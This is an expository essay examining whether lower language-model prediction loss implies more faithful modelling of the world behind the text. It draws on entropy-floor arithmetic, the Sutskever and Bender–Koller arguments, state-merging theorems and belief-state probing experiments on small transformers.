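# Does better language-model loss imply more faithful modelling of the world that generated the data?

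## What prediction loss measures, and what faithful modelling could mean

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that could come next. Developers train a neural network to do this by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives more probability to what comes next in a very large body of writing. They track its loss, which is its average prediction error on text it did not see in training. The error is larger when the model gives less probability to the word or piece of a word that comes next.

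As losses have fallen, models have become better at translation, question answering and many other tasks, and researchers disagree about why. Some hold that text is a by-product of a world of people, places and events, and that a program can predict text well only by modelling that world. Others answer that a program can predict well by relying on shallow regularities of wording, or on a wrong picture of the world. Part of the difficulty is that "modelling the world", unlike "loss", has no exact meaning.

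### From next-token prediction to loss

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023), a guide for general readers, describes the usual way of choosing them, which is to start from single characters and repeatedly add the most frequent adjacent pair to the vocabulary as a new token until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one.

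The model's penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is measured in bits, so the penalty for a probability of 1 is zero, for 1/2 it is one bit, and for 1/4 it is two bits. Natural logarithms give the penalty in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The loss, also called cross-entropy, is the average penalty per token over held-out text.

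Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in their textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, that the penalty at each position depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, however it spread the rest among other tokens. The model also predicts each token from the true preceding text, never from its own earlier guesses, so the loss does not directly measure how consistent the model stays when it writes at length. The sum of the penalties over a text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole text.

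Many papers report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss (2 raised to the loss in bits, or *e* raised to the loss in nats). It can be interpreted as the effective number of equally likely next tokens. *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0*, a short introduction to the subject, explains that perplexity is 1 for a model that gives the test text probability 1, equals the vocabulary size for a model that gives every vocabulary entry the same probability, and is infinite for a model that gives probability zero to something that then occurs. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexity depends on how many tokens a text breaks into, so comparisons between models with different tokenizers are unreliable. Dividing the total number of bits by the number of characters instead of tokens avoids this problem.

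### The entropy floor

Even a perfect predictor pays something, because earlier text rarely fixes what comes next. Write p(x) for the probability with which token x really follows, and q(x) for the model's probability. On average the model pays

loss = −Σ p(x) log q(x),

where the sum runs over all tokens. Now add and subtract Σ p(x) log p(x), which changes nothing. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026), a paper on reasoning in language models, uses this step, and the expression falls into two parts:

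loss = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)].

The left-hand part is the entropy of the data. It depends only on p, so improving the model cannot lower it. This is the entropy floor, the lowest loss any predictor could reach. The idea that printed English has such a floor goes back to Claude Shannon's work in 1948. The right-hand part is the excess loss, the amount by which the loss exceeds the floor. It equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data distribution to the model, which is zero when q equals p for every token and positive otherwise. For running text, p and q both depend on the preceding context, so each part becomes an average over contexts, weighted by how often each context occurs.

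*VJEPA* (2026), a paper on predictive world models, explains the two parts in terms of codes. The loss is the number of bits needed to store the data with a code designed for q. The entropy is the number of bits the best possible code would need, and the KL divergence is the number of extra bits needed because the code was designed for the wrong probabilities.

A source might emit one of three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, while a model assigns each a probability of 1/3.

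| Token | True probability | Penalty for a perfect predictor | Penalty for a uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1.585 bits |
| B | 0.25 | 2 bits | 1.585 bits |
| C | 0.25 | 2 bits | 1.585 bits |
| Average | | 1.5 bits | 1.585 bits |

The floor is 1.5 bits. Lascarides gives a code in lecture notes for this sort of case that averages exactly 1.5 bits, with 0 for the common token and 10 and 11 for the other two. The uniform guess has a loss of 1.585 bits, an excess of 0.085. The KL formula gives the same excess, since the common token contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.333) = 0.2925 and the two rarer tokens together contribute −0.2075. In perplexity, the floor is 2.83 and the uniform guess is 3.

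That is a small excess for a model that has learned nothing about the source except its list of tokens. Accuracy can hide a much larger excess. Suppose another model gives A a probability of 0.98 and the other two tokens 0.01 each. Its top guess is always A, as is the perfect predictor's, so both have an accuracy of 50 percent. But its loss is about 3.34 bits, more than double the floor. A model can therefore match the perfect predictor's accuracy while its loss is far from the best possible, so a result about accuracy can't be read as a result about loss.

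The floor does not depend on the parameters, so lowering the loss is the same as lowering the KL divergence. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) states this as a theorem and divides the divergence that remains after training into a part due to imperfect optimisation and a part that no setting of the parameters could remove. Researchers can compute the floor only for artificial data whose probabilities they chose themselves. As Lascarides points out, nobody knows the true probabilities behind English, so its floor is also unknown, although scaling studies estimate one. Researchers can still compare two models without knowing the floor, because it cancels when both are evaluated on the same text with the same tokens. The difference between their losses then equals the difference between their KL divergences.

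The algebra has no term for whatever produced the text. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) uses the same decomposition for models trained on particle jets, the sprays of particles that come out of high-energy collisions. The decomposition would apply equally if the tokens were chess moves or random digits. Lower loss guarantees a smaller average distance between two sets of probabilities over tokens, and any claim beyond that needs a further argument.

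### The claim and its denial

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of that further argument. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from his time as OpenAI's chief scientist, Patel raised the worry that a system trained to predict what people write can at most match people. Sutskever answered that a system good enough at predicting the next token must understand "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He reasoned that a predictor has to compress the statistics of text, and that to do this it has to understand what in the world produces them. Since people wrote the text, that includes their thoughts, feelings and ideas, all of which he thought a learner could deduce from next-token prediction. He added that a model this good should be able to guess, "to a pretty decent degree", how a person far more able than any real one would behave.

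In *Inside OpenAI* (2023), Stanford eCorner's transcript of a talk from April that year, Ilya Sutskever described prediction as "the way you operationalize understanding". He also relied on a premise that the compression argument does not need, that artificial neurons may not be so different from biological ones.

A toy calculation shows why the compression argument has force. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), a hidden variable decides whether an answer in the data is the correct one or a random draw from the possible answers. Suppose there are four possible answers and the hidden variable comes up "correct" half the time. A model that has memorised the right answers but cannot tell which case it is in does best by assigning probability 0.625 to the right answer and 0.125 to each of the others, for an average loss of about 1.55 bits. A model that can also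 tell which case it is in has zero loss in the truthful cases and a loss of two bits in the random ones, for an average of one bit. If the earlier text reveals the hidden variable, a model that learns to use it can therefore reduce its loss by more than half a bit per answer. Sutskever conjectures that ordinary text is full of such hidden variables and that training finds them.

Serrano and colleagues make a similar but more modest claim. Fluency alone can improve a model's predictions up to a point, but to improve further the model must absorb other information. They give the example of a sentence about the year in which the Continental Congress signed the Declaration of Independence. "1501" would be a fluent ending, and only something like historical knowledge favours "1776".

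The claim that lower loss means more faithful modelling has two versions, which are easy to confuse. One is that a model whose loss is low enough must have modelled the world, which fits Sutskever's talk of predicting "well enough". The other is that every reduction in loss makes a model more faithful. People need this second version if they read a new model's lower loss as a sign of deeper understanding. It is much stronger, since a model can also lower its loss by learning more about punctuation.

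*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) is the classic argument that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning, however much form it gets. Bender and Koller define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and something outside language, namely the intentions speakers use them to convey.

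Their thought experiment concerns two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and connected by a telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies very accurately. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can only reply with something B used to say, such as "great job". When a bear attacks A and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

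The octopus in this story fails in two ways, and only the second would raise its loss. First, it could not pick out a coconut if somebody put one in front of it. No amount of text would expose that, so a model could reach the entropy floor and still have the defect. Second, if the octopus cannot work out what B would say about sticks and bears, it predicts B's reply badly, and its loss on that message is high. Bender and Koller expect text-only learners to predict poorly in new situations like this one. Sutskever could agree that such a learner has not understood, but deny that good predictors will be like that. Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got a useless reply, but the failure of a weak early model is little evidence for or against an argument of principle.

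Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They deny that it could learn to execute programs, because code alone does not include what happens when it runs. Colleagues pointed out that GitHub has many unit tests, short programs that state which output should follow from which input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get at the meaning of Java from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, and they call this partial grounding. Whether a learner needs that equipment from outside, or can acquire it by prediction, is an empirical question. Their concession narrows the disagreement, which is partly about the word "meaning" and partly about what real text contains.

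### Which world?

"The world that generated the data" can refer to at least four things. For a local newspaper's report that a river rose three metres overnight, the first is the text distribution, which includes how often such reports go on to mention sandbags. The second is the writer, who has a deadline, a house style and a hazy memory of last year's flood. The third is the situation itself, the river and its height. The fourth is the causes of that situation, such as rainfall and the shape of the valley.

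Evidence about one of these may tell us little about the others. Sutskever's own example concerns writers, whose thoughts and feelings he expects a model to deduce. Bender and Koller warn against confusing what a speaker intends with the facts, since speakers make mistakes and sometimes lie. If most reporters exaggerate the height of floods, the model with the lowest loss reproduces the exaggeration. It models the writers faithfully but is an unreliable source for the height of the river. Jurafsky and Martin give a subtler example, in which a model may learn to associate professors with male pronouns from sentences that begin "The professor said that he". This association may accurately describe the text but misrepresent professors. Jurafsky and Martin note that nothing in next-token training enforces truth.

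### Three kinds of fidelity

Chess is a clearer case because everyone can agree on what the world is. A game transcript is a list of moves, and a model can train on millions of transcripts without being given a picture of a board. Such a model could be faithful to its source in three separate senses.

Fidelity to the text distribution means giving each continuation the probability it has in the data. If 40 percent of the games that open with a certain move continue with a certain reply, a faithful model gives that reply a probability of 0.4. Loss directly measures only this kind of fidelity, which is perfect when excess loss is zero.

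Fidelity to state means distinguishing different situations and treating different descriptions of the same situation alike. In chess, the state is the arrangement of the pieces plus a few facts that aren't visible on the board. For example, two games can have every piece on the same squares while castling is legal in only one, because in the other the king moved and came back. A model faithful to state distinguishes these two games. The sequences 1. d4 Nf6 2. c4 e6 and 1. c4 e6 2. d4 Nf6 lead to the same state, so the model should allow the same moves after both.

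It need not give those moves the same probabilities, however. People who open with one pawn may have different habits from people who open with the other, so the move order can carry information about the player, which a perfect predictor would use. Whether using it counts as being unfaithful to the state depends on whether "the state" means the board alone or includes the player. Researchers reporting results about state therefore need to say which facts they counted as part of it.

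A model is faithful to mechanism if it uses the rules or causes that produced the data, so that its predictions hold when conditions change. For chess, these are the rules of movement and capture. A model that used these rules could name the legal moves even with the pieces scattered at random, in a position no sensible game would reach. A model that had only a vast stock of typical positions and replies might do nearly as well on ordinary games but fail on the random positions.

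Many experiments score models by something coarser than any of these, such as the share of predicted moves that are legal. A program that picks an arbitrary legal move in each position scores 100 percent on that measure but has a very high loss. A model can also, in principle, have a loss close to the entropy floor on master games while breaking the rules in positions that masters almost never reach, because those positions barely affect the average loss. A perfect predictor is more constrained, since it must distinguish any two histories that lead to different continuations, but real models are not perfect.

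### Pretrained models and assistants

The claim and its denial both concern pretrained models, which have learned only to predict text. The assistants that most people use have been trained further, in two stages that Jurafsky and Martin describe. In instruction tuning, developers still minimise cross-entropy, but on instructions paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, they show the model pairs of continuations, one marked as accepted and the other as rejected, and train it to produce the accepted one.

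After those stages, a model's probabilities no longer estimate how often a continuation occurs in the original text, and its developers are no longer trying to lower its loss on that text. An assistant's correct answers and mistakes on physics questions may come from pretraining, the later stages or both. Bender and Koller make a similar distinction when they exempt systems trained on data with explicit semantic labels, such as reading comprehension sets, because those data contain more than form.

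## Theory: what a perfect predictor must track

The best argument that low loss requires a model of the world starts with a predictor that treats two different situations as one. It has to give both the same probabilities. If text continues differently in the two, those probabilities are wrong for at least one of them, which raises the loss. We can state exactly how much the loss rises and which situations a predictor can confuse without raising it.

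### What it costs to confuse two states

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, assumes a finite list of world states, each with some probability of being the true one. The true state and the context (the text so far) fix the probability of every next token. An encoding gives each state a code and merges states that have the same code. A decoder then predicts the next token from only the code and the context. The theorem gives the lowest loss any decoder can reach with a given encoding.

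The proof first finds the best decoder. When several states share a code, the decoder can do no better than average their next-token probabilities, weighting each state by how likely it is. The loss of that decoder then splits into two parts:

best loss = entropy of the next token given the context and the true state + average Jensen–Shannon divergence among merged states.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far several probability distributions are from their weighted average. It is the mean of the KL divergences from each distribution to that average, calculated with the same weights. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It also equals the information the next token would carry about which of the merged states is the true one, so it measures what the code discards by merging them.

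The second part of the loss is an average of terms that can't be negative, so it is zero only if every term is zero. If two states share a code but have different next-token probabilities in some context that training includes, at least one term is positive, and the loss stays above the first part no matter how good the decoder is.

Suppose two states are equally likely. In one, the next token is "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, and in the other the probabilities are reversed. A decoder given the state has an average loss of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.469 bits. If the encoding merges the states, the decoder's best prediction is 0.5 for each token, which gives a loss of 1 bit. Merging therefore adds 0.531 bits of loss. The Jensen–Shannon formula gives the same number, since the KL divergence from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) is 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531, and the other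 state contributes the same by symmetry. The added loss falls quickly as the states become more alike. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it is only 0.029 bits.

This makes one version of the claim precise, namely that a model with low enough loss must have modelled the world. With finitely many states, some harmful merge raises the loss by the smallest amount, and an encoding whose loss exceeds the first part by less than that amount can't have made any harmful merge. In the example, any encoding with a loss below 1 bit must keep the two states apart. Nobody knows how small that amount is for ordinary text, and it may be tiny.

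The theorem concerns fidelity only to the parts of the state that affect the text. According to Dalla Riva, a perfect predictor might merge states either because no text could reveal how they differ or because the training text never does, though other text could. The most compact encoding with no excess loss merges states in both cases, so it keeps exactly the distinctions that the training text supports. With broader training text, a perfect predictor may have to draw new distinctions, but it can never drop old ones.

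A small experiment by Dalla Riva illustrates the dependence on training text. Dalla Riva trained small models on code in Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets, and varied how much of the code kept its brackets. Dalla Riva then compared each model's loss on intact code with its loss on the same code with the brackets shuffled. The two losses were practically equal when none of the training code had brackets (a difference of −0.002). Loss was lower on the intact code by 0.46 when a tenth of the training code had brackets, and by 0.78 when all of it did. The training data had no labels marking code as balanced or unbalanced. This is a weak test of whether the models tracked nesting, because shuffling also breaks local patterns such as the runs of closing brackets that end many Lisp expressions.

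A more serious gap between the theorem and a real language model is that the theorem's encoding takes the true state as input, whereas a language model has to infer the state from text. The theorem's contexts carry no evidence about which state is true. If the text in the example gives no clue, the entropy floor for any model that learns from text alone is 1 bit. The floor of 0.469 bits applies only to a predictor that receives the true state as input. Dalla Riva also stresses that the theorem describes the best attainable loss and does not show that training will reach it.

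### Exact prediction in a finite automaton

The first of those gaps disappears in worlds where the sequence so far determines the state. For example, the moves of a chess game determine where the pieces are, and a taxi's starting point and every turn since determine where the taxi is. Vafa, Chen and colleagues treat such worlds as finite automata in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). A finite automaton has finitely many states and fixed rules that give the next state for each combination of state and token. Some tokens are invalid in some states. For example, "east" is invalid at a junction where no street leads east. The automaton's language is the set of all sequences with no invalid tokens.

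Vafa and colleagues say that a model recovers the automaton if, after every valid sequence, it gives positive probability to exactly the valid continuations of every length. They define exact next-token prediction the same way, but only for continuations of a single token. They prove that the two conditions are equivalent.

A long continuation is valid only if each token is valid after the tokens before it, and a model gives the continuation positive probability only if it gives each token positive probability in turn. A model that matches the automaton at every step therefore matches it on sequences of any length. The converse holds because a single token is a continuation of length one.

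This result is stronger than it may look, although the definition covers only the next token. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, any two states in an automaton without redundant states differ in at least one valid continuation, though it may be a long one. A model with exact next-token prediction must reproduce all these differences, so if two histories lead to different states, its predictions must differ at some point along some continuation. For taxi directions, such a model would amount to an implicit street map.

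The result does not settle the larger question, for three reasons. First, "exact" refers only to which tokens get positive probability, not how much they get, so even a program that picks arbitrary legal chess moves meets the standard. Second, a model with perfect loss meets it only if the data include every valid continuation. Suppose the masters in a chess database never play a certain legal but suicidal move. A perfect predictor of those games gives that move zero probability, so it matches the text distribution completely but has not recovered the rules of chess. Third, the proposition requires exactness after every valid sequence, so it guarantees nothing about a model that is exact after nearly all of them.

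### Belief states

Most text only partly specifies the situation it describes. Someone who has read only the headline "River bursts its banks" can't tell how high the water is, so a good prediction of the next sentence has to allow for several heights. The ideal summary of what a reader knows is a list of the possible situations with a probability for each. Researchers call this list a belief state, a technical term that does not imply a mind.

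Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) explain the idea in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* with a source simple enough to follow the beliefs by hand. It emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, over and over. It has three hidden states, called Zero, One and Random here after the token that comes next. A source of this general type, which moves between hidden states by chance and emits a token with each move, is a hidden Markov model.

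An observer who joins at an unknown moment should give each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is a 1. The source could have been in One, which always emits a 1, or in Random, which does so half the time, but not in Zero. One is therefore twice as likely as Random. After emitting the token, the source moves from One to Random or from Random to Zero, so the observer should now give a probability of 2/3 to Random and 1/3 to Zero. To make this update, the observer uses Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each state by the chance that it would have emitted the observed token and rescaling so that the total is one, and then moves each probability to the state that comes next.

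Three of the beliefs that an observer can reach in this way are worth comparing.

| Tokens seen so far | Belief state | Probability that the next token is 1 | If it is 1, probability that a 0 follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Zero, One and Random at 1/3 each | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | Zero and One at 1/2 each | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | Random for certain | 1/2 | 1 |

All three beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next token. An observer who merged them would predict that token just as well but the one after it badly. To minimize loss over a whole sequence, a predictor must distinguish any two histories that lead to different futures, however distant the difference. This is why training on the next token alone can reward a model for information about the far future.

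Shai and colleagues cite an earlier proof that an optimal recurrent network, which carries a fixed-size summary from each token to the next, must keep in that summary everything in the past that bears on the entire future. A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, can look back at all the earlier tokens in its context for each prediction, so in principle it could discard a distinction and work it out again later. The proof therefore leaves open whether transformers hold belief states at all, and Shai and colleagues set out to test the hypothesis that they do.

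### Looking for belief states in transformers

They trained a small transformer on sequences from a hidden Markov model called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief about which state the source is in corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Plotting the correct belief for every possible sequence gives a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They could calculate this pattern exactly because they had built the source, but they never showed it to the network.

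A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in the text, and every layer reads this list and adds to it. In this network the list had 64 numbers. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear probe, which estimates the three probabilities of the belief state as weighted sums of these numbers, and the plotted estimates formed the fractal. It emerged gradually during training, and it was still there when they fitted the probe on only 20 percent of the data and plotted the other 80 percent. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the probe put every point near the centre of the triangle, which shows that the probe could not have produced the pattern by itself.

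Mess3 is a less demanding test than it looks, because the belief and the next-token probabilities determine each other, so a network that predicts the next token well already has the information. The paper's second source avoids this problem. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise, and many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next token. The probe failed on every individual layer, including the final one, but succeeded on all the layers together. The network represented distinctions between beliefs that it did not need for its next prediction. Distances between points in the recovered pattern closely matched distances between true beliefs (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched distances between next-token predictions (0.31).

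In the same experiments, the lowest possible loss was known for both sources, and the probe's error fell as a network's loss approached that minimum. For these small worlds, then, lower loss went with more faithful tracking of the state.

However, perfect prediction does not guarantee that a linear probe will find the beliefs. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer, whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand, that predicts the second source perfectly without holding the beliefs in linear form. Training tends to produce the linear pattern, but perfect prediction does not require it. The 2024 experiments also left open whether the networks used the patterns they contained.

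In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how a transformer can produce correct beliefs when it processes tokens in parallel but Bayes' rule updates on them one at a time. In a one-layer network trained on Mess3, they found that the attention step, which combines information from earlier positions, treats each earlier token as separate evidence. It starts from the average belief and adds a correction for each token, and the corrections shrink with distance. In one version of Mess3, each step back multiplied a token's weight by about 0.55. The result is a different fractal from the correct one, because adding separate corrections ignores interactions between tokens. The next part of the layer then reshapes this fractal into nearly the correct one, so the network reaches approximately correct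 beliefs without following the standard Bayesian procedure.

Real situations have many parts, and the number of possible combinations grows very fast as parts are added. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five small sources side by side and combined their outputs into a single token with 432 possible values. Nothing in the data indicated that each token had five components. A joint belief about all five sources needs 242 dimensions, whereas five separate beliefs need only ten. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's activations, so the network had found the parts and tracked them separately.

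The next experiment added noise by replacing the true token with a random one with a certain probability. An observer can't tell when this has happened, so the correct beliefs about the five sources become linked, and treating them separately makes predictions somewhat less accurate. At every noise level, the networks still reached roughly the ten-dimensional form within a few hundred training steps. With heavy noise, they later expanded to a fuller form, which lowered the loss. With light noise, they kept the simpler form, which raised the loss only slightly. Reducing the loss therefore pushed the networks towards the correct beliefs only where the remaining error was large enough to matter.

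The newest of these studies, *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), tests whether a network's predictions depend on such beliefs. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues trained transformers on the joint output of two simple automata, each of which responded to what the other had just emitted. Linear probes recovered the correct belief about each automaton almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). The researchers then replaced the network's belief about one automaton with a belief from a different sequence and left its belief about the other unchanged. The network's predictions moved about 98 percent of the way to what Bayes' rule would give for the altered beliefs. This shows that the predictions depend on those beliefs, which probes alone can't show. The method did not work for every process they tried.

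These networks are all small, and their training data came from sources with only a few hidden states. For a board game or a natural language, the full belief state would have more dimensions than the residual stream does. Shai and colleagues conclude that a language model which tracks beliefs must do so in compressed form, and they leave open what information the model would keep.

### A belief about the process is not the process

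These results support a more careful statement than Sutskever's. Shai and colleagues quote his remark about understanding the reality behind a token, and call the intuition natural but not formal. In their account, an optimal predictor must learn how the source works and also infer from each new context which state the source is in. The result of that inference is the belief state, which describes an observer's uncertainty about the source. For example, the source may be in the state that emits a random bit while the observer still has to spread probability over all three states.

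For this reason, predicting a sequence can take more memory than generating it. The cycle of 0, 1 and a random bit has three hidden states, but an observer who starts without knowing the current state can pass through seven belief states. The source behind the second experiment has five hidden states and 36 belief states, and Mess3 has three hidden states and infinitely many belief states. In the flood example, the reporter knows the height of the river, while someone predicting the report must consider many possible heights and also allow for the reporter's habits.

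Seeing less of the process can make the task even harder. Ehrlich and colleagues compared networks that received the outputs of both automata in a pair with networks that received the outputs of only one. By their calculation, an ideal observer needs 8 dimensions when it sees both outputs and about 22 when it sees one, because missing outputs make its beliefs about the two automata depend on each other. The networks also used more dimensions with partial observation, averaging 27 compared with 16 under full observation. Text records only a small part of the events behind it, so a perfect predictor of text would, if anything, need a more complicated internal state than those events suggest.

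A perfect predictor might also have the wrong picture of how the events came about. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same distribution over sequences, so predicting the sequences cannot reveal which model produced them. The patterns in the experiments match beliefs about the smallest model that would produce the data, whatever actually produced them. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained networks on sequences that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate, but that a device with a single quantum bit could. The activations of both transformers and an older type of recurrent network mapped onto the possible states of a quantum bit. Nothing in the networks or the training sequences was quantum. The quantum description is just a very compact way to keep track of what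 the past implies about the future.

The same caution applies to the separate beliefs about two automata. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any joint sequence can be written as the output of two agents responding to each other. A network that divides its beliefs between two agents may therefore have found a useful way to divide up the data even if no two agents ever existed. On this evidence, a perfect predictor has fidelity to state in the sense that it keeps every distinction that affects the text that follows. This does not imply fidelity to mechanism, because different mechanisms with identical outputs have identical losses. The difference would appear only if conditions changed and the mechanisms began to produce different outputs.

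### The last bits

This mathematics doesn't show in what order a model will learn things, or how much of the world it will have learned when its loss is good but not optimal. The writer Gwern Branwen addressed these questions with an informal argument in his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), and many people who expect a lot from larger models still rely on it.

The argument, like that of Serrano and colleagues, starts from the limits of fluency. Once a model has learned common words, spelling, grammar and how to follow the topic of a passage, most of the remaining avoidable error is on tokens that surface patterns can't predict well, such as the last line of a calculation, the name of the character who had the key, or the reply of someone who has just heard a lie. To predict those better, the model has to do something like arithmetic, keep track of objects, or reason about what people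 know. On this view, reducing the last bits of loss requires reasoning, so a small improvement late in training can reflect a large gain in ability.

Learning to reason could lower a model's loss only slightly. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a chain of reasoning, and a model that can't follow the chain has to guess among four equally likely answers. Guessing adds 2 bits to the loss on that token, so learning to reason perfectly would lower the average loss by 0.0002 bits per token. A developer could easily overlook such a small change, even though it would mean the model had learned to reason.

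The theorems above support part of this. If reasoning leads to a better prediction in some context, a model that lacks it has excess loss and can't reach the minimum without making up for it. But the argument also assumes that the easily learned regularities run out before the harder ones become worth learning. That is an empirical claim, and there are reasons to doubt it. Text contains an enormous supply of rare names, dates, quotations and personal quirks, and memorising more of them lowers the loss just as reasoning does, so a model's final improvements could come from memorising trivia. The argument also doesn't rule out a shortcut that achieves most of the available gain on the hard tokens but would fail elsewhere.

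Researchers can test this argument by breaking the loss down by token to see where a better model has improved. Branwen's account would gain a good deal of support if late reductions in loss came mostly from tokens that depend on a calculation or on keeping track of a situation. Reductions that came mostly from rare names and stock phrases would be poor evidence of reasoning.

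## Theory: why a nearly perfect predictor can miss it

A predictor with zero excess loss must distinguish any two situations that lead to different text. Real models have some excess loss, but nobody knows how much because the entropy floor of ordinary text is unknown. A model could come close to the floor and still lack knowledge that would improve its predictions in only a few places. Even a model at the floor can be wrong about matters that its training text doesn't settle.

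### Rare distinctions are cheap

In the earlier yes-or-no example, merging the two states raises the loss by 0.531 bits. If the distinction matters in only one context in 10,000, ignoring it adds about 0.00005 bits per token. If one token in 20 is a comma, lowering the average loss on commas by 0.001 bits would reduce the overall loss by the same amount.

This is a problem for Branwen's argument about the last bits of loss. He is right that a small improvement can reflect a large gain in ability, but the same arithmetic means that a model with little excess loss left can still lack important abilities. A model 0.01 bits above the floor could be missing nearly 190 separate distinctions of this kind, or it could have learned them all and be slightly worse at punctuation.

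Dalla Riva works out which distinctions a learner would give up first if it were penalised for complexity. The learner minimises its loss plus a penalty, β, for each bit of information that its encoding keeps about the state. Keeping two equally likely states apart takes one bit, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the loss by more than β. A distinction that lowers the loss by 0.531 bits in every context is worth keeping as long as β is below 0.531. If it matters in only one context in 10,000, the learner should drop it once β passes about 0.00005. In this simple model, the learner therefore loses rare distinctions first. Dalla Riva does not claim that ordinary training minimises this sum of loss and penalty.

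The best defence of Branwen's argument is that many rare contexts may require the same skill. Learning to add, for example, lowers a model's loss on every sum, whereas memorising one answer lowers it only on that sum. If 1,000 different contexts each account for one in 10,000 predictions, and the same skill lowers the loss by 0.531 bits in each, learning it lowers the average loss by about 0.05 bits. This is a reason to expect training to favour general skills over trivia, but it doesn't apply to a fact that matters in only one rare context.

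### A near-perfect score without a board

A score based on valid moves can hide even more. Vafa and colleagues show this with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for *n* discs. Play continues until the board is full, even if someone lines up four discs. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is invalid only if its column is full.

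A program that gives every column a probability of 1/7, whatever the earlier moves, keeps no record of the board. If the board is 1,000 rows high, each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, and it is full in only one of those 1,001 cases. All seven columns are therefore open in (1000/1001)⁷ of the states, or 99.3 percent, and in those states any move the program picks is valid.

This is consistent with the earlier proof that exact next-token prediction recovers the automaton, because the program is not exact in the other 0.7 percent of states, where everything it lacks shows up. Vafa and colleagues explain the difficulty by comparing the sequences of moves that could follow two boards. The interior consists of the sequences that are valid on both boards. The boundary consists of the sequences that are valid on one board but fail on the other only at the last move. For one pair of boards,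 the shortest boundary sequence has four moves and the longest has 30, while a vast number of sequences as long as 29 moves are valid on both. A test that looks one move ahead therefore can't tell whether a model distinguishes these boards.

The 99 percent is the share of states with valid guesses, not a loss. The program's loss depends on how people play. If they usually reply next to the opponent's last disc, 1/7 is a poor estimate on nearly every move, and the loss is far above the floor. If they choose at random among the open columns, the program's probabilities are exactly right until the first column fills. Its loss is then 0.22 bits per move above the floor, and the gap grows as more columns fill. With random play the columns all fill near the end of the game, so the gap averages only about 0.03 bits per move over a whole game, against a total loss of about 2.8. In that case, the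 program gets close to the floor without any record of the board. Still, 0.03 bits is about 600 times the loss from missing the rare distinction above, so training would push a network much more strongly to learn to count discs.

### Distinctions that the training text never draws

Minimizing loss gives a model no incentive to learn some distinctions. If every text in a corpus concerns adults, the corpus is the same whether or not a drug is dangerous to children. A model can therefore predict the corpus perfectly without learning whether the drug is dangerous to them, and this gap in its knowledge matters only when somebody asks about giving the drug to a child.

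In Dalla Riva's terms, the contexts in which people use a model can separate states that its training contexts did not. The model then has an excess loss in use even though it had none in training. Better prompting cannot always fix this. If a model's predictions are the same for the textual evidence of two different states, whatever else the prompt contains, then adding worked examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning will not make it tell the states apart, and its weights would have to change.

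Further training on text that does draw the distinction can change them, and a small amount may be enough. Dalla Riva measures how strongly a body of text separates two states by the average distance between the next-token probabilities they lead to. Write s₀ for this separation in the original text, s₁ for the separation in the added text, and ε for the separation a model needs before it picks up the difference. If s₀ is below ε and s₁ is above it, the added text must make up more than

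α* = (ε − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

of the mixture. If the original text does not separate the states at all, the added text separates them by 0.5 and the model needs 0.01, then α* is 2 percent.

In one of Dalla Riva's experiments, small models read pieces of Lisp code, some of which ended with a token stating whether the brackets balanced. The loss on that token was 25.6 for models trained without such tokens and 0.19 for models trained with them throughout. This gap is weak evidence that the tokens taught the models anything new about brackets, since the first group had never seen the token. It is a clear example, though, of a question that the original text did not train models to answer.

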